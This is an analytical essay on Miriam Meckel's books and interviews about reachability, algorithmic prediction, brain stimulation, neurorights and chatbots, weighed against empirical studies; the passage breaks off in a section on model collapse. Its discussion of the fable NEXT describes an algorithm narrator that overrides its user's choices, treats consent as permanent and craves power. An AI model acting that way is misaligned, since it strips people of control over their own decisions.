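# Miriam Meckel on what digital technology and AI do to thinking, attention and autonomy

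## Constant reachability and the predictable person, 2007 to 2013

Miriam Meckel (born 1967) is a German communication scholar, journalist and entrepreneur who has written since 2007 about what digital technology does to attention, judgement and freedom of choice. She taught communication science at the University of Münster from 1999 to 2001, then was government spokeswoman and a state secretary in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, until 2005. She is now a full professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. In 2014 she became the first woman to edit *WirtschaftsWoche*, Germany's leading business weekly, and in 2017 she became its publisher. According to VATMH's *Miriam Meckel*, a profile from the organisation behind the Thomas Mann House in Los Angeles, she holds a fellowship there from September to December 2026 and wants to prepare citizen dialogues that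 AI would moderate and analyse. In 2020 she co-founded ada Learning, which sells training in skills for the future. She therefore has a business interest in AI education when she recommends learning as the answer to a new technology, though her books of 2007 to 2013 predate the company.

Those books share a concern with autonomy, a person's ability to form their own judgements and direct their own life. Over the six years, the threat Meckel describes shifts from other people, who call and write at all hours, to software that records what a person does and predicts what they will do next.

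### Open to calls and messages at all times

*Das Glück der Unerreichbarkeit* (2007), or "the happiness of being unreachable", is about constant reachability, or being available for calls and messages at all times. Its subtitle refers to ways out of the "communication trap". In 2007 constant reachability mostly meant e-mail and the mobile phone; the first iPhone went on sale that year. The usual complaint is that a message in the middle of a task breaks concentration, and a phone left on after work extends work into the evening. Meckel's remedy, as the title indicates, is time when nobody can get through.

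Nobody forces anyone to answer a message at dinner, but the "trap" can be understood as a coordination problem. Senders learn from each quick reply to expect another, and once everyone in an office answers within minutes, a colleague who waits until morning looks careless. Someone who switches off alone then risks more than someone who does so together with colleagues, which limits what advice to individuals can achieve.

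Some of the pull also comes from people themselves. Günter Burkart's study of the mobile phone draws on 60 interviews, questions put to school classes and systematic observation, according to its publisher, Campus. Burkart writes of enthusiasm for the device, an inner restlessness that makes people reach for it wherever they turn up, and nervousness when the other person doesn't answer at once despite always carrying a phone. This nervousness helps to explain the trap, because the caller who is made nervous by silence will feel obliged to reply when someone else calls an hour later. Interviews of this kind can show that people have such feelings, but not how common the feelings are or how much of the restlessness was there before the phone.

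Meckel wrote about overload at work from her own experience of burnout in *Brief an mein Leben* ("letter to my life", 2010), which later became a television film. *Miriam Meckel's "Brief an mein Leben (Letter to my Life)"*, a short notice on niepelt.ch, summarises the book: a stay in a burnout clinic forces her to slow down, and she discovers yoga, meditation and family constellations, a form of group therapy, and thinks about the role of workers and about handwritten letters. The title of her 2007 book treats unreachability as a pleasure a person could choose, whereas here the clinic imposes the pause after that choice has failed. One person's case can't separate the effect of messages from the effect of having too much to do.

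Experiments can measure the effects of interruptions, at least over short stretches of work. Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke ran one soon after the first book and published it as *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008). They gave 48 people a batch of office e-mails to answer and compared undisturbed work with work interrupted by questions by phone and instant message. Whether the questions concerned the task made no difference. The interrupted participants finished sooner, in a little over 20 minutes against nearly 23, excluding the time spent on the interruptions, and the quality of their answers did not suffer. But they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

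This counts against the claim that interruption simply makes people worse at their jobs. The participants compensated by working faster, which put them under more strain. But the experiment covered well under an hour of fairly routine correspondence, so it doesn't show whether people can keep compensating through a working day, or whether they can do so at all when the work needs two hours of quiet thought.

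In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), a randomised trial with 467 participants, Noah Castelo and colleagues used an app to block all internet access on participants' smartphones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on computers. One group started at once and the other two weeks later, so the researchers could compare blocked with unblocked phones over the same period. Attention, measured with a computer task, improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. Mental health and well-being improved too, and the researchers attributed part of the gain to people spending more time with others in person, exercising or outdoors.

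The trial's best-known figure, that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, is weaker evidence than it seems, because 87.5% would do so if each outcome were an independent coin toss. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence, but it also has limits. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block running for at least ten of the fourteen days. All participants also knew what the researchers had taken away, which could raise their self-reported well-being more easily than their scores on an attention task.

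The trial's design matters as much as its result for Meckel's argument. Participants lost mobile e-mail but could still receive calls and texts, so they stayed largely reachable in the 2007 sense. The trial is good evidence that a phone with full internet access wears down attention, but much weaker evidence about the effects of phone calls. Phones had changed by 2025, and the strongest support for the worry of 2007 concerns a kind of device that hardly anyone owned when Meckel wrote the book.

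### From interruption to prediction

In 2011 Meckel changed both subject and form with *NEXT. Erinnerungen an eine Zukunft ohne uns* ("memories of a future without us"), whose narrator is an algorithm looking back on a world that once belonged to people. In the paperback edition (Meckel, 2013), the narrator introduces itself as the reader's personal algorithm, one of a legion.

The fable makes an argument in three steps, the first of which is that services record what people do. The narrator has data on its user's reading, meals, train and plane journeys, shoe size, contacts, credit card numbers and shopping receipts. The publisher's description in Schweitzer Online's *NEXT* describes people buying the books Amazon suggests, listening to the music Apple recommends and befriending those whom Facebook considers a match.

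Software then infers from the record what a person will choose next. Meckel describes this with a play on the German verb *rechnen*, to calculate. Someone created the algorithm to calculate. It finds that the human is *berechenbar*, which means both calculable and predictable, and decides to *einrechnen* the human, to count them in as one more quantity. In this last step, the narrator accepts only the parts of a person that fit its systems and discards what resists calculation, including indecision, ambivalence and undirected feeling, as relics. Similarly, an ordinary website never suggests a certain book or acquaintance because nothing in the person's record pointed to it.

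The third step does not follow from the first two, though, and I𝗇 the story it is easy to miss this.

Suppose a reader has clicked on football seven times out of ten and on opera three times. If software gives all ten places to the likeliest click, it shows ten items about football and none about opera, although the reader chose opera fairly often. If it fills the places in proportion to past clicks, three go to opera, and a designer can also reserve one for something the reader has never clicked on. These designs all use the same record and forecast, but only the first narrows what the reader sees. Someone who sees only football can click only on football, so next month's record will seem to confirm the forecast. The loss of variety therefore results from the designer's choice of ranking, and criticism should address that choice.

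A correct forecast does not by itself take away anyone's autonomy. A waiter who knows a regular's order has decided nothing for them, as long as they can still ask for something else. Meckel's narrator, however, orders what its user needs without asking first and insists that it knows the user's wishes better than the user does. The user then no longer exercises their own judgement. This part of *NEXT* is the closest to Meckel's later work on what she calls the "incapacitation of thinking" and on AI agents, which carry out a sequence of tasks on their own.

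The narrator also treats consent as permanent. In its view, a user who once let it calculate with their data has agreed for good, and on behalf of every life that comes after. European Union law has moved the other way, and since 2018 its data protection rules have let people withdraw consent and, in many cases, demand that a company delete their data.

In the narrator's account, humans lost control because they took the algorithms for tools, handed over the "virtual joystick" and did not grasp that their own existence was at stake. The narrator rejects the idea that they gave up on purpose, knowing they could not keep pace. This is the most plausible part of the fable, since people could lose control without any conspiracy, through a long run of convenient handovers, none of which looks like a decision about freedom. Meckel then makes it less plausible by giving the algorithms a hunger for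 power and a belief that evolution was heading towards them all along. No recommendation system of 2011 wanted anything, but the three steps don't depend on that half of the story.

One scene connects the book to the 2007 theme of reachability. The user forgets the algorithm for hours, sometimes days, and sits in an armchair with a stack of paper, so the data exchange stops. The narrator looks for regularities but finds almost nothing to record except an occasional page turn, and it has no access to what is on the page. Nothing it offers can distract the reader. It concludes that algorithms must occupy this state of mind. While the reader concentrates, the algorithm gets almost no data, so being unreachable also makes the reader unpredictable. The scene is dated in one respect, because a reading app can log which page someone is on and how long they stay there.

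Meckel made a related case in her own voice in "Menschen und Maschinen" ("humans and machines"), an essay that bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, published in its journal in February 2012. It moves from the personalised internet, under the heading "I am my profile", to people who join their bodies to machines, such as a Parkinson's patient with an implanted brain stimulator. The device eases the patient's tremor but impairs speech, and both effects reverse when it is switched off. Meckel concludes that as computers grow more powerful, people will no longer be able to observe a difference between human and machine intelligence. In her view, a difference nobody can observe has in effect ceased to exist, so a computer only has to seem human.

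The second half of that inference is too hasty. A forged banknote is still a forgery even if every shopkeeper accepts it, because of who printed it. Similarly, a tip from a friend and a tip from a shop's software may read alike, but the shop wants to sell something, so a person who cares about directing their own life has reason to know which they are reading. Meckel titled her 2013 book *Wir verschwinden* ("we are disappearing"), which moves the future without us in the subtitle of *NEXT* into the present.

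### Do people miss the lucky find?

Researchers can study the loss of chance discoveries more readily than the rest of this argument, and Meckel helped to study it herself. In *Online Serendipity*, Lutz, Hoffmann and Meckel (2017) cite her 2012 essay among the works that treat algorithmic filtering as a threat to serendipity, the unexpected find that proves valuable. They argue that the more material there is online, the more strictly it has to be filtered, so a growing supply can leave each person with less variety. Many filters select by similarity, connecting users with like-minded users and matching content to earlier choices. But social networks may also encourage serendipity, because they keep people in touch with distant acquaintances, who know things that close friends don't.

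The data come from an online survey of German internet users in September 2013, with quotas for age and gender. Respondents answered questions about the online service they had used most recently. Four statements measured serendipity, or lucky finds, for instance whether the person had gained unexpected insights they found valuable. A single question measured satisfaction with the service. Using data from 1,173 people, the researchers estimated how serendipity related to satisfaction and to three possible sources: trust in the internet, confidence in one's own online skills, and self-disclosure, meaning how complete and up to date a user's profile was.

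| Service | Respondents | What went with more lucky finds | Did lucky finds go with higher satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 709 | Trust, confidence, self-disclosure | No |
| Social networks | 272 | Self-disclosure | Yes |
| Information services | 192 | Confidence, trust | No |

Across all services combined, lucky finds had no significant relation to satisfaction. Lutz and colleagues conclude from this that online services "need not worry" about losing serendipity through filtering. This is a striking conclusion for Meckel to put her name to five years after the essay. They suggest that people who shop or search with a purpose may find surprises a nuisance, while people browsing a social network are open to them.

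The result for self-disclosure is harder to reconcile with *NEXT*. In the fable, the user's world shrinks as the algorithm collects more information, but in the survey, people who had told a shop or a social network more about themselves reported more lucky finds. However, the essays are mostly about the click data that companies collect in the background, which differs from a profile that someone fills in. The survey was also carried out at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the disclosure or the lucky finds came first. People who are keen to explore may be more likely both to fill in their profiles and to stumble on things.

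So the survey gives the essays little support but doesn't refute them. It didn't measure filtering, so it cannot show whether personalised services produce fewer surprises than unpersonalised ones. The null result for information services, which include search engines and online newspapers, rests on only 192 people, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Satisfaction is also an odd measure for testing a warning about autonomy, because the story in *NEXT* predicts contented users. On the first page, its narrator promises the user that life is easy and beautiful for those who accept the arrangement.

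However, if that defence means that contented and discontented users both confirm the warning, no satisfaction survey can count against it, and Meckel needs a different test. The obvious one would compare what the same people see and then choose with personalisation switched on and off. Asking people about the finds they remember is no substitute, because it would miss the books they were never shown.

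## Brain stimulation and the right to one's own thoughts, 2017 and 2018

In April 2017 Meckel tried out an app-controlled device in Boston that sends a weak electric current through two electrodes on the head. The current is supposed to act on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat and digestion, and to leave the user more energetic or more relaxed. Meckel tells the story at the start of *Mein Kopf gehört mir* ("my head belongs to me", 2018), whose opening chapters bpb has published online. After the stimulation, she became so energetic that she vomited several times and could neither eat nor sleep for the next 36 hours. *Own Your Mind*, a New Books in German notice for foreign publishers, instead presents the sleeplessness as part of the procedure, an experiment "involving thirty-six hours without sleep". In that version, the lack of sleep could itself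 have made her ill.

Meckel's face still looked dented where the front electrode had been when she was back in Berlin days later. She hadn't noticed until someone else saw it. She looks like a stranger to herself in photographs from that time, and she takes this as a metaphor for the book's subject.

Meckel uses the word "brainhacking" for the use of technical means to make one's thinking faster, more precise or better. Weeks after Boston, she spoke about it at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The talk's German title, as given in re:publica's *pre:view* of the programme, means "my head no longer belongs to me". The book's title drops the "no longer", which turns the complaint into a demand. Meckel gives several arguments for that demand, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

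### Tuning an organ that nobody fully understands

Meckel urges caution because scientists still know so little about the brain. Jeff Lichtman, a cell biologist at Harvard, asks his students to imagine everything there is to know about the brain as a kilometre and to guess how far science has come. They guess between 250 and 750 metres, but his own answer is just under ten centimetres. Meckel therefore thinks it is naive to expect simple technical tricks to control the brain, and says it would be good to understand it in all its details before anyone starts manipulating it.

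That standard is too strict. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthesia since the 1840s, though scientists still argue about how it causes unconsciousness. The Parkinson's implant in Meckel's own 2012 essay would not meet the standard either. Doctors accept such treatments because they have measured their effects on patients, and researchers can do the same for brain stimulation.

Most of the relevant research concerns transcranial direct current stimulation, which typically passes one to two milliamperes between electrodes on the scalp. This makes neurons more or less likely to fire without directly triggering them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults did mental exercises with either real or sham current. Those who got real current did slightly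 better afterwards on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and handle information for a short time. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, which puts the average person in the stimulated group ahead of about 58% of the sham group. On tasks that people had not practised, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Meckel quotes the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who saw the final goal as raising fluid intelligence and so making people smarter. The trials have not come close to this. The evidence for treating illness is somewhat better but still weak. *Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Treatment of Depression*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found moderate improvement in symptoms, but the evidence was of low quality and there were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

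The usual side effects are minor. *A review on the reporting and assessment of adverse effects* (Carther-Krone and Ko, 2025), which covers a more precisely targeted form of the technique, found mostly tingling, itching and burning under the electrodes. In *Completion rate and safety of non-invasive brain stimulation for upper limb dysfunction*, a 2026 review of stroke patients, 16.4% of those who received stimulation had an adverse event, compared with 6.5% of controls. Nearly all the events were mild, and the only serious ones were two seizures in people who had received magnetic stimulation, a different method. However, *The efficacy and safety of transcranial direct current stimulation*, a 2026 review of patients with ADHD, warns that many trials record side effects inconsistently or incompletely. Low counts may therefore partly reflect a failure to ask participants about side effects.

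These figures also come from supervised use, whereas Meckel is writing about gadgets that people buy for themselves. Ramasawmy, Bikson and colleagues (2026), in *Home use of low-intensity transcranial electrical stimulation in clinical practice*, write that the safety record of clinics applies at home only if the user follows the tested protocol and the device meets proper standards. Burns have occurred only when people did not follow established practice. Researchers had to stop one home trial for depression with 11 patients after five cases of skin lesions, even though the patients had been trained in person.

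Meckel's 36 hours don't fit this pattern of itching and headaches. Her case may be a rare reaction or a coincidence, such as a stomach infection, and there is no way to tell without a sham session. In *Device Changes Your Mood with a Zap to the Head*, a reporter for MIT Technology Review describes feeling relaxed and clear-headed for about 45 minutes with a similar device from the start-up Thync, but that account doesn't prove the device caused the effect either. Meckel doesn't name the device she used, and the reviews' findings may not apply to it, because researchers mostly test known doses on equipment built for the purpose.

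So a more modest version of her argument still holds. As far as anyone has measured, healthy people gain little from the current, and at home they lose some of the protection that makes it safe in a clinic.

### A changed brain and a changed person

Meckel argues that manipulating the brain means manipulating the personality, because the brain holds the personality's core. This argument is too broad, since learning a language also changes the brain, and Meckel herself describes how upbringing, habit and reward shape a child's brain. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, is much more permissive in Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), an interview about her book of the same name. She lists drinking a glass of wine and deciding to go to law school among the ways people may choose to change their brains.

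It matters more whether someone can notice a change and reverse it. The story of the dented face is more persuasive on this point than the general claim. If Meckel could overlook a mark on her own forehead for days, someone whose caution or temper had shifted might overlook that too, because they would be judging with the altered brain. The Parkinson's patient in her earlier essay could switch off the stimulator and get his speech back. A lasting change that the person can't detect would need an outside check, unlike 45 minutes of calm.

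Meckel also has an objection that doesn't depend on electrodes. If speed and efficiency become the measure of thinking, the slow, ambivalent, hesitant person fails the test, and she refuses to call what remains thinking. She points out that nobody has a good idea by sitting down and resolving to have one. The algorithm that narrates *NEXT* threw out the same human traits, and an employer could do so just by timing people's work.

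### 299 euros a month

Meckel uses the term neurocapitalism for an economy in which a person's chances in life depend entirely on cognitive performance, and money can buy that performance. Her example is a subscription that connects the brain to a data cloud for 299 euros a month. Anyone who can't pay gets "Hartz IV" for their greying cells, a joking reference to Germany's basic unemployment benefit at the time, and joins what she calls the brain precariat.

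Nobody sold such a connection in 2018. The product she mentioned in her talk cost 300 dollars and used an electrode attached to the head, according to re:publica's *re:view*. Hoppen and Spitzmüller summarise her prediction in *Brainhacking*, the organisers' report of the talk, as a "neural class divide" in which people who can't afford an implant won't find a job.

If two equally good applicants compete for one post, each has an even chance. If only one subscribes, that person becomes the favourite. If both subscribe, their chances are even again, but each pays 3,588 euros a year and neither can cancel alone without falling behind. Constant reachability trapped people in the same way.

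This is why Meckel wants more than the freedom to say no. She writes that self-determination includes the right not to have to choose something. The book's title echoes "Mein Bauch gehört mir" ("my belly belongs to me"), the slogan German women used in the 1970s to campaign for abortion rights.

But she concedes that anyone who wants to extend or alter their mental powers with drugs, electric current or a computer connection may do so. "So viel Freiheit darf sein" ("that much freedom is allowed"), she adds. This concession is in tension with her argument from competition, because other people's free choices create the pressure. One way to reconcile them would be to leave the choice to individuals and forbid employers and universities to ask for enhancement. That would stop open demands, but an employer could still hire whoever works fastest without asking why they are fast.

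Meckel treats two complaints as one, that the poor can't afford enhancement and that everyone may have to buy it. Subsidizing it would solve the first problem but worsen the second. If the state paid the 299 euros, there would be no brain precariat, but people who didn't want enhancement would lose their last good excuse for refusing it.

Farahany seems to contradict Meckel outright. She calls for a right to cognitive liberty, meaning self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, and says, "It is not a zero-sum game." One person's right takes nothing from another's, but a job that goes to an enhanced applicant is lost to the other one. Farahany's definition protects people who want to change their brains and people whom someone else tries to change. It offers less to people who would rather stay as they are when that choice puts them at a disadvantage.

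Competition can force people to buy brain stimulation only if it works, and a gain of 0.19 standard deviations on a memory exercise will not decide many job interviews. The warning about neurocapitalism therefore concerns a product that doesn't exist yet. It would become urgent if somebody built an implant with large and lasting effects.

### The refrigerator and the car

Meckel expects people to accept such a product because they have accepted convenience before. She wrote in 2018 that in a few years refrigerators would decide when to reorder fruit and vegetables, and washing machines when to run on the cheapest electricity. A little later, self-driving cars would choose the fastest route. She calls these developments first steps towards an "Entmündigung des Denkens", an incapacitation of thinking. Until 1992, "Entmündigung" was the legal term in Germany for declaring an adult unfit to manage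 their own affairs.

The washing machine is her weakest example. Its owner wants clean clothes and a low bill, and nobody valued working out the tariff at two in the morning as an exercise of judgement. More is at stake with the car, because speed is only one reason to choose a road. A driver who can ask for the coast road instead still decides what matters and leaves only the calculation to the car. Owners start to lose their judgement when they can't change the criterion or forget that there is one. A refrigerator that reorders last month's shopping saves a trip, but if a supermarket pays to influence the order, it also serves the supermarket's interests.

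So convenience by itself is not a loss of judgement. Meckel's phrase "first steps" implies that people who hand over small decisions become less able or less willing to make large ones, but her examples can't show this. Researchers have since looked for such effects in people who hand mental work to chatbots.

Her reading of history is also too sweeping. She writes that technologies eventually prevail if they make life more pleasant, and that the brain will become a node in the network once medicine and engineering allow it. If that were certain, a right to refuse would come too late. But she ends the same chapter by saying that people will have to shape this new world, which assumes they can.

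### Who may read a brain

A brain-computer interface can read neural activity, influence it or do both, as the neuroscientist Pascal Fries explains in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Pacemakers for the Brain* (2026). The arguments so far concern putting something into the brain, while Meckel's remaining argument is about reading it. She quotes the old song "Die Gedanken sind frei", in which thoughts are free because nobody can guess them, and replies that with the right interface nobody would need to guess. In *Mein Kopf gehört mir* she asks who would own the copyright in a thought taken from someone's head, and whether there will be a data protection regulation for thoughts. She argues that much of freedom consists in other people being unable to see what one feels and wants, and calls the corresponding right mental self-determination.

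This is Meckel's strongest argument because it doesn't depend on a device far beyond current technology. Farahany told Judicature that consumer headsets already detect tiredness and relaxation reliably, though they are worse at detecting words and images, and that employers use such sensors to track workers' fatigue and attention. An employer who knows when each employee is bored knows something the employee could once keep private. Farahany also said that recent work on decoding whole sentences had brought the technology close to mind reading. By 2025 her emphasis had changed. In *Die wirkliche Gefahr liegt in der Erosion der Autonomie* (Farahany, Kennaway and Bösel, 2025), she treats full mind control as science fiction and sees the greater threat in subtle influence and the trade in people's thoughts.

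Lawyers disagree about whether this calls for a new right. In *Neurorechte*, Hertz (2023) weighs a proposed human right to mental self-determination against the existing freedom of thought. Farahany would rather extend existing rights. She says freedom of thought is absolute, but courts have mostly applied it to religion and belief, while privacy covers more and has to be balanced against other interests.

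Chile went furthest. In 2021 its congress amended the constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped bring about the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued the company over what it did with his recordings. In 2023 the supreme court ruled for him. According to Farahany's summary of the decision in Judicature, the court found that Emotiv lacked the necessary certification, had not assessed the effect on his mental privacy, and needed his explicit consent to use his brain data for research or any other purpose.

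In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive data covered by their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2025. Both 2024 laws also cover signals from nerves outside the brain. This matters for devices such as the wristband described in a passage that Farahany and colleagues quote. It reads electrical activity in the muscles and could detect an early tremor, or words the wearer forms but decides not to type. But California's definition excludes anything a company infers from non-neural data, so a firm that works out someone's mood from their clicks, as the narrator of *NEXT* would, holds no neural data under that state's law.

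UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It says that employers who use the technology should be transparent and obtain explicit consent, and that children should not use it for non-medical purposes. Germany is still discussing the matter. The German Ethics Council held a public hearing in March 2026, where the physician Philipp Kellmeyer spoke about mental integrity. *Mentale Integrität und Vulnerabilität als ethische Herausforderungen bei Neurotechnologien* (Kellmeyer, 2026) covers the same subject.

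The Chilean ruling and the American state laws provide some of the data protection for thoughts that Meckel asked about, by restricting what companies do with recordings of brain activity. They do not establish the right she proposed not to have to choose enhancement, so an applicant who loses a job to someone with a better implant could not rely on any of them.

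## Chatbots, language and human creativity, from 2022

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, was the first widely used product of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. It predicts what somebody would write next, much as the algorithm that narrates *NEXT* predicts what its user will choose. In *Alles überall auf einmal* ("everything everywhere all at once"), an introduction for general readers published in March 2024, Meckel and Léa Steinacker call ChatGPT's release the "iPhone moment" of AI. Steinacker is a social scientist and journalist who founded ada Learning with Meckel. The book gives the founding year as 2018 rather than 2020. It is more hopeful than Meckel's earlier books, and argues that AI remains a tool and should support people and make them better.

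### Coffee with milk

Meckel and Steinacker explain language models with the sentence "Ich trinke gerne Kaffee mit Milch" ("I like to drink coffee with milk"). If it appears millions of times on the internet, ChatGPT calculates that "milk" is very likely to follow "I like to drink coffee with". They therefore call such models imitation machines. The models learn from human data how people think, speak and act, but don't understand them. When a chatbot declares its love to a user, as Microsoft's Bing did to the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, it is estimating word probabilities and has no concept or experience of love.

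A model can't predict the next word by counting, although the coffee example makes it look that way, because most of what people type into a chatbot has never appeared before in exactly that form. To continue a legal argument sensibly, a model has to use regularities that extend far beyond the last few words. Researchers still disagree about whether to call that understanding. Saying that a model "predicts the next word" describes its output but doesn't explain how the model produces it.

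The authors write that if people cannot tell whether a person or an AI made a text or a picture, the machine's creative power is real for those people. They find the same idea in Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed in 1950 to test whether a computer could pass as a person in a written conversation. A century earlier, Ada Lovelace had held that a machine creates nothing and only does what people order it to do. According to the book, Turing replied by asking what the difference would be if a machine could make people believe something was original. The authors call this a constructivist approach and comment, "Wahrnehmung schafft Wirklichkeit" (perception creates reality).

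Meckel and Steinacker take Turing to mean that people will no longer be able to tell computers from humans. Their premise that people struggle to make this distinction holds up well. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), a paper on training data, cites studies in which people relied on faulty rules of thumb to spot AI-written text. But Turing's own forecast was more modest, since he expected that after five minutes an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling computer from human, compared with 50% for guessing.

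The conclusion is a more careful version of the inference in Meckel's 2012 essay that a difference nobody can observe has ceased to exist. The words "for them" make it easier to defend, since a reader who laughs at a joke has really laughed, whoever wrote it. But the authors don't apply the principle to love, because they insist that the chatbot feels nothing, however convincing its declaration is. Meckel's later remarks on creativity prevent them from defending both positions by saying that creativity is a quality of the work, which readers can judge, while love is a state of whoever declares it.

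### An office with 9,600 workers

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. To illustrate this scale, the authors imagine an office tower with 96 floors and 100 people on each, who compile an encyclopedia by answering 175 billion questions at one minute each. The authors then asked successive versions of GPT how long this would take.

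| Version | Answer | What the answer amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0264 weeks | About four and a half hours, enough for roughly 2.6 million questions |
| GPT-4 | Just under 35 years | Correct if everyone works around the clock (34.7 years) |
| A later GPT-4 | About 152 years | Correct for eight-hour days and 250 working days a year |

Dividing 175 billion questions by 9,600 workers gives 18,229,167 minutes, which is 37,977.4 working days of 480 minutes, or 151.9 years. Meckel and Steinacker write that the 35-year answer "comes closer" to the truth, but the question as they describe it didn't mention working hours, so both 35 and 152 years are right.

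They present the last version as more reliable and print its reply in full. The reply gives 37,977.0147 days, while the correct figure is 37,977.4306. The error disappears when the years are rounded, but it is awkward in a passage that warns readers about chatbot arithmetic, and the authors print it without comment.

They conclude that language models can't really calculate, and get usable results only when they find what they need in their training data. Their own example suggests otherwise. Nobody had written about this office tower before, so the answer cannot have been in the training data. The model had learned a procedure and the convention of the eight-hour day, and applied both to new numbers with one small error. Their conclusion is also out of date, since by November 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for years.

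### Bestowed authority

In *We must never humanise AI*, an interview with Fischer De Santi for the website of the Swiss retailer Migros, Meckel returns to the limits of language models. The interview is undated, but she mentions the e-mail in which Elon Musk's "Department of Government Efficiency" told American civil servants to justify their jobs, which places it in 2025. She calls language models "masters of rhetoric, but not guardians of the truth" and says that users give them whatever authority they appear to have. She even objects to saying that AI "lies", because the word makes it sound human.

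This is in tension with the constructivist step. In the book, what people perceive becomes real for them, but in the interview Meckel wants people to withdraw the authority they perceive in chatbots. The two positions are compatible if authority that people bestow can have real effects without being deserved, as when a patient who trusts a fake doctor still takes the pills. But then users can't tell from their perception of a chatbot whether their trust in it is justified, which is what they most need to know.

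Meckel is right to object to the word "lies" when a chatbot has got a fact wrong. Someone who suspects a lie looks for a motive, when checking the answer would be more useful. But her rule is hard to keep, and she breaks it herself. She calls the models masters of rhetoric, uses them as a "sparring partner", and writes with Steinacker that the bot apparently isn't interested in the office workers' need for sleep.

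People also humanise AI in some respects but not others. In Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 56% of 13- to 18-year-olds believed that AI systems used for companionship can think or understand, while 77% rejected the idea that they can feel. Many of these teenagers therefore agree with Meckel about feelings but disagree with her about understanding. A warning against humanising AI would be more useful if it specified the mistake, such as taking a fluent "I love you" as evidence that the AI loves the user.

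### Courage, leaps and error

Asked whether ChatGPT can create something new, Meckel answers "yes and no". She says people have always drawn inspiration from others, but distinguishes this from simple recombination. In her view, AI won't spontaneously create a completely new style of art, because revolutionary ideas take courage, leaps and error, and only humans are capable of these. She now judges creativity by who made the work, whereas in the book it was enough that nobody could tell whether a human or a machine had made it.

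Mathematics offers a hard test. On a cube, the shortest route along the edges from one corner to another never needs more than three edges. The Hirsch conjecture extended this idea to flat-sided solids in higher dimensions. It held that the shortest route on a solid with n sides in d dimensions never needs more than n − d edges, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3. The question matters for linear programming, the search for the best plan under given limits, because a standard method, in its textbook form, moves along edges from corner to corner.

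Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in 2010 with a solid that needed about 5% more edges. That left a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allowed the number of edges to grow only as fast as some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected it to be true and others false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026) writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that he had put it to Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, in 2010. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof, along with a proof of the other problem Kalai had posed to Polymath, the sunflower conjecture, which is about overlaps within large collections of sets.

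"Simple recombination" doesn't describe the disproof. It surely combines known techniques, but so did Santos's, and no earlier text contained the answer. As for error, a program can make thousands of failed attempts with little loss. A mathematician needs courage because ten years on the wrong problem can ruin a career, which helps explain why few people attempt such problems. But a program has no career to lose, and the proof itself doesn't require courage.

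Meckel's narrower claim about art still stands, mainly because a mathematical result can't test it. People had posed the Hirsch problem precisely, and software could check the solution. A new style of painting doesn't solve a set problem, and it counts as a success only if other artists and the public take it up. The word "spontaneously" also makes the claim harder to refute, since people nearly always ask an AI system for something. The disproof wasn't a revolution in practice either. Huiberts sees little practical relevance in it, because working software doesn't follow the simplified model that the conjecture describes.

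Her reaction also bears on bestowed authority. She hadn't looked at the proof, but she believed the result because Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, had certified it. Her trust rested on a check that other people can repeat, not on eloquence. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no such check, so Meckel's warning fully applies.

### More good stories, more of the same

AI might make the people who use it less original, even if it can produce original work itself. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) by having about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But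 those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

Each writer therefore has a reason to accept the help, although readers as a group get less variety. Meckel hopes AI will be a source of new perspectives and fears for human originality, but neither view fully explains this result, because the people who benefit are not the ones who lose out.

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model that its developers had tuned on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the untuned base model. This resembles the point about rankings in *NEXT*, that variety depends on a choice designers make. In an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, published in 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found that the loss of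 variety can affect one group more than another. AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American style.

All three experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how much variety current models offer. They also compared people who used the same model, and a population that uses several very different systems might lose less variety.

### Does AI consume itself?

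Meckel has predicted that AI is "consuming itself". She told Migros that if it learns only from AI-generated content, the result is an echo chamber, "a kind of algorithmic incest", which she says researchers know as "catastrophic forgetting" or "model collapse". These terms describe different problems. Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a network on a new task overwrites what it had learned for an old one, which can occur in a single model trained only on human-written data. Model collapse requires several generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output.

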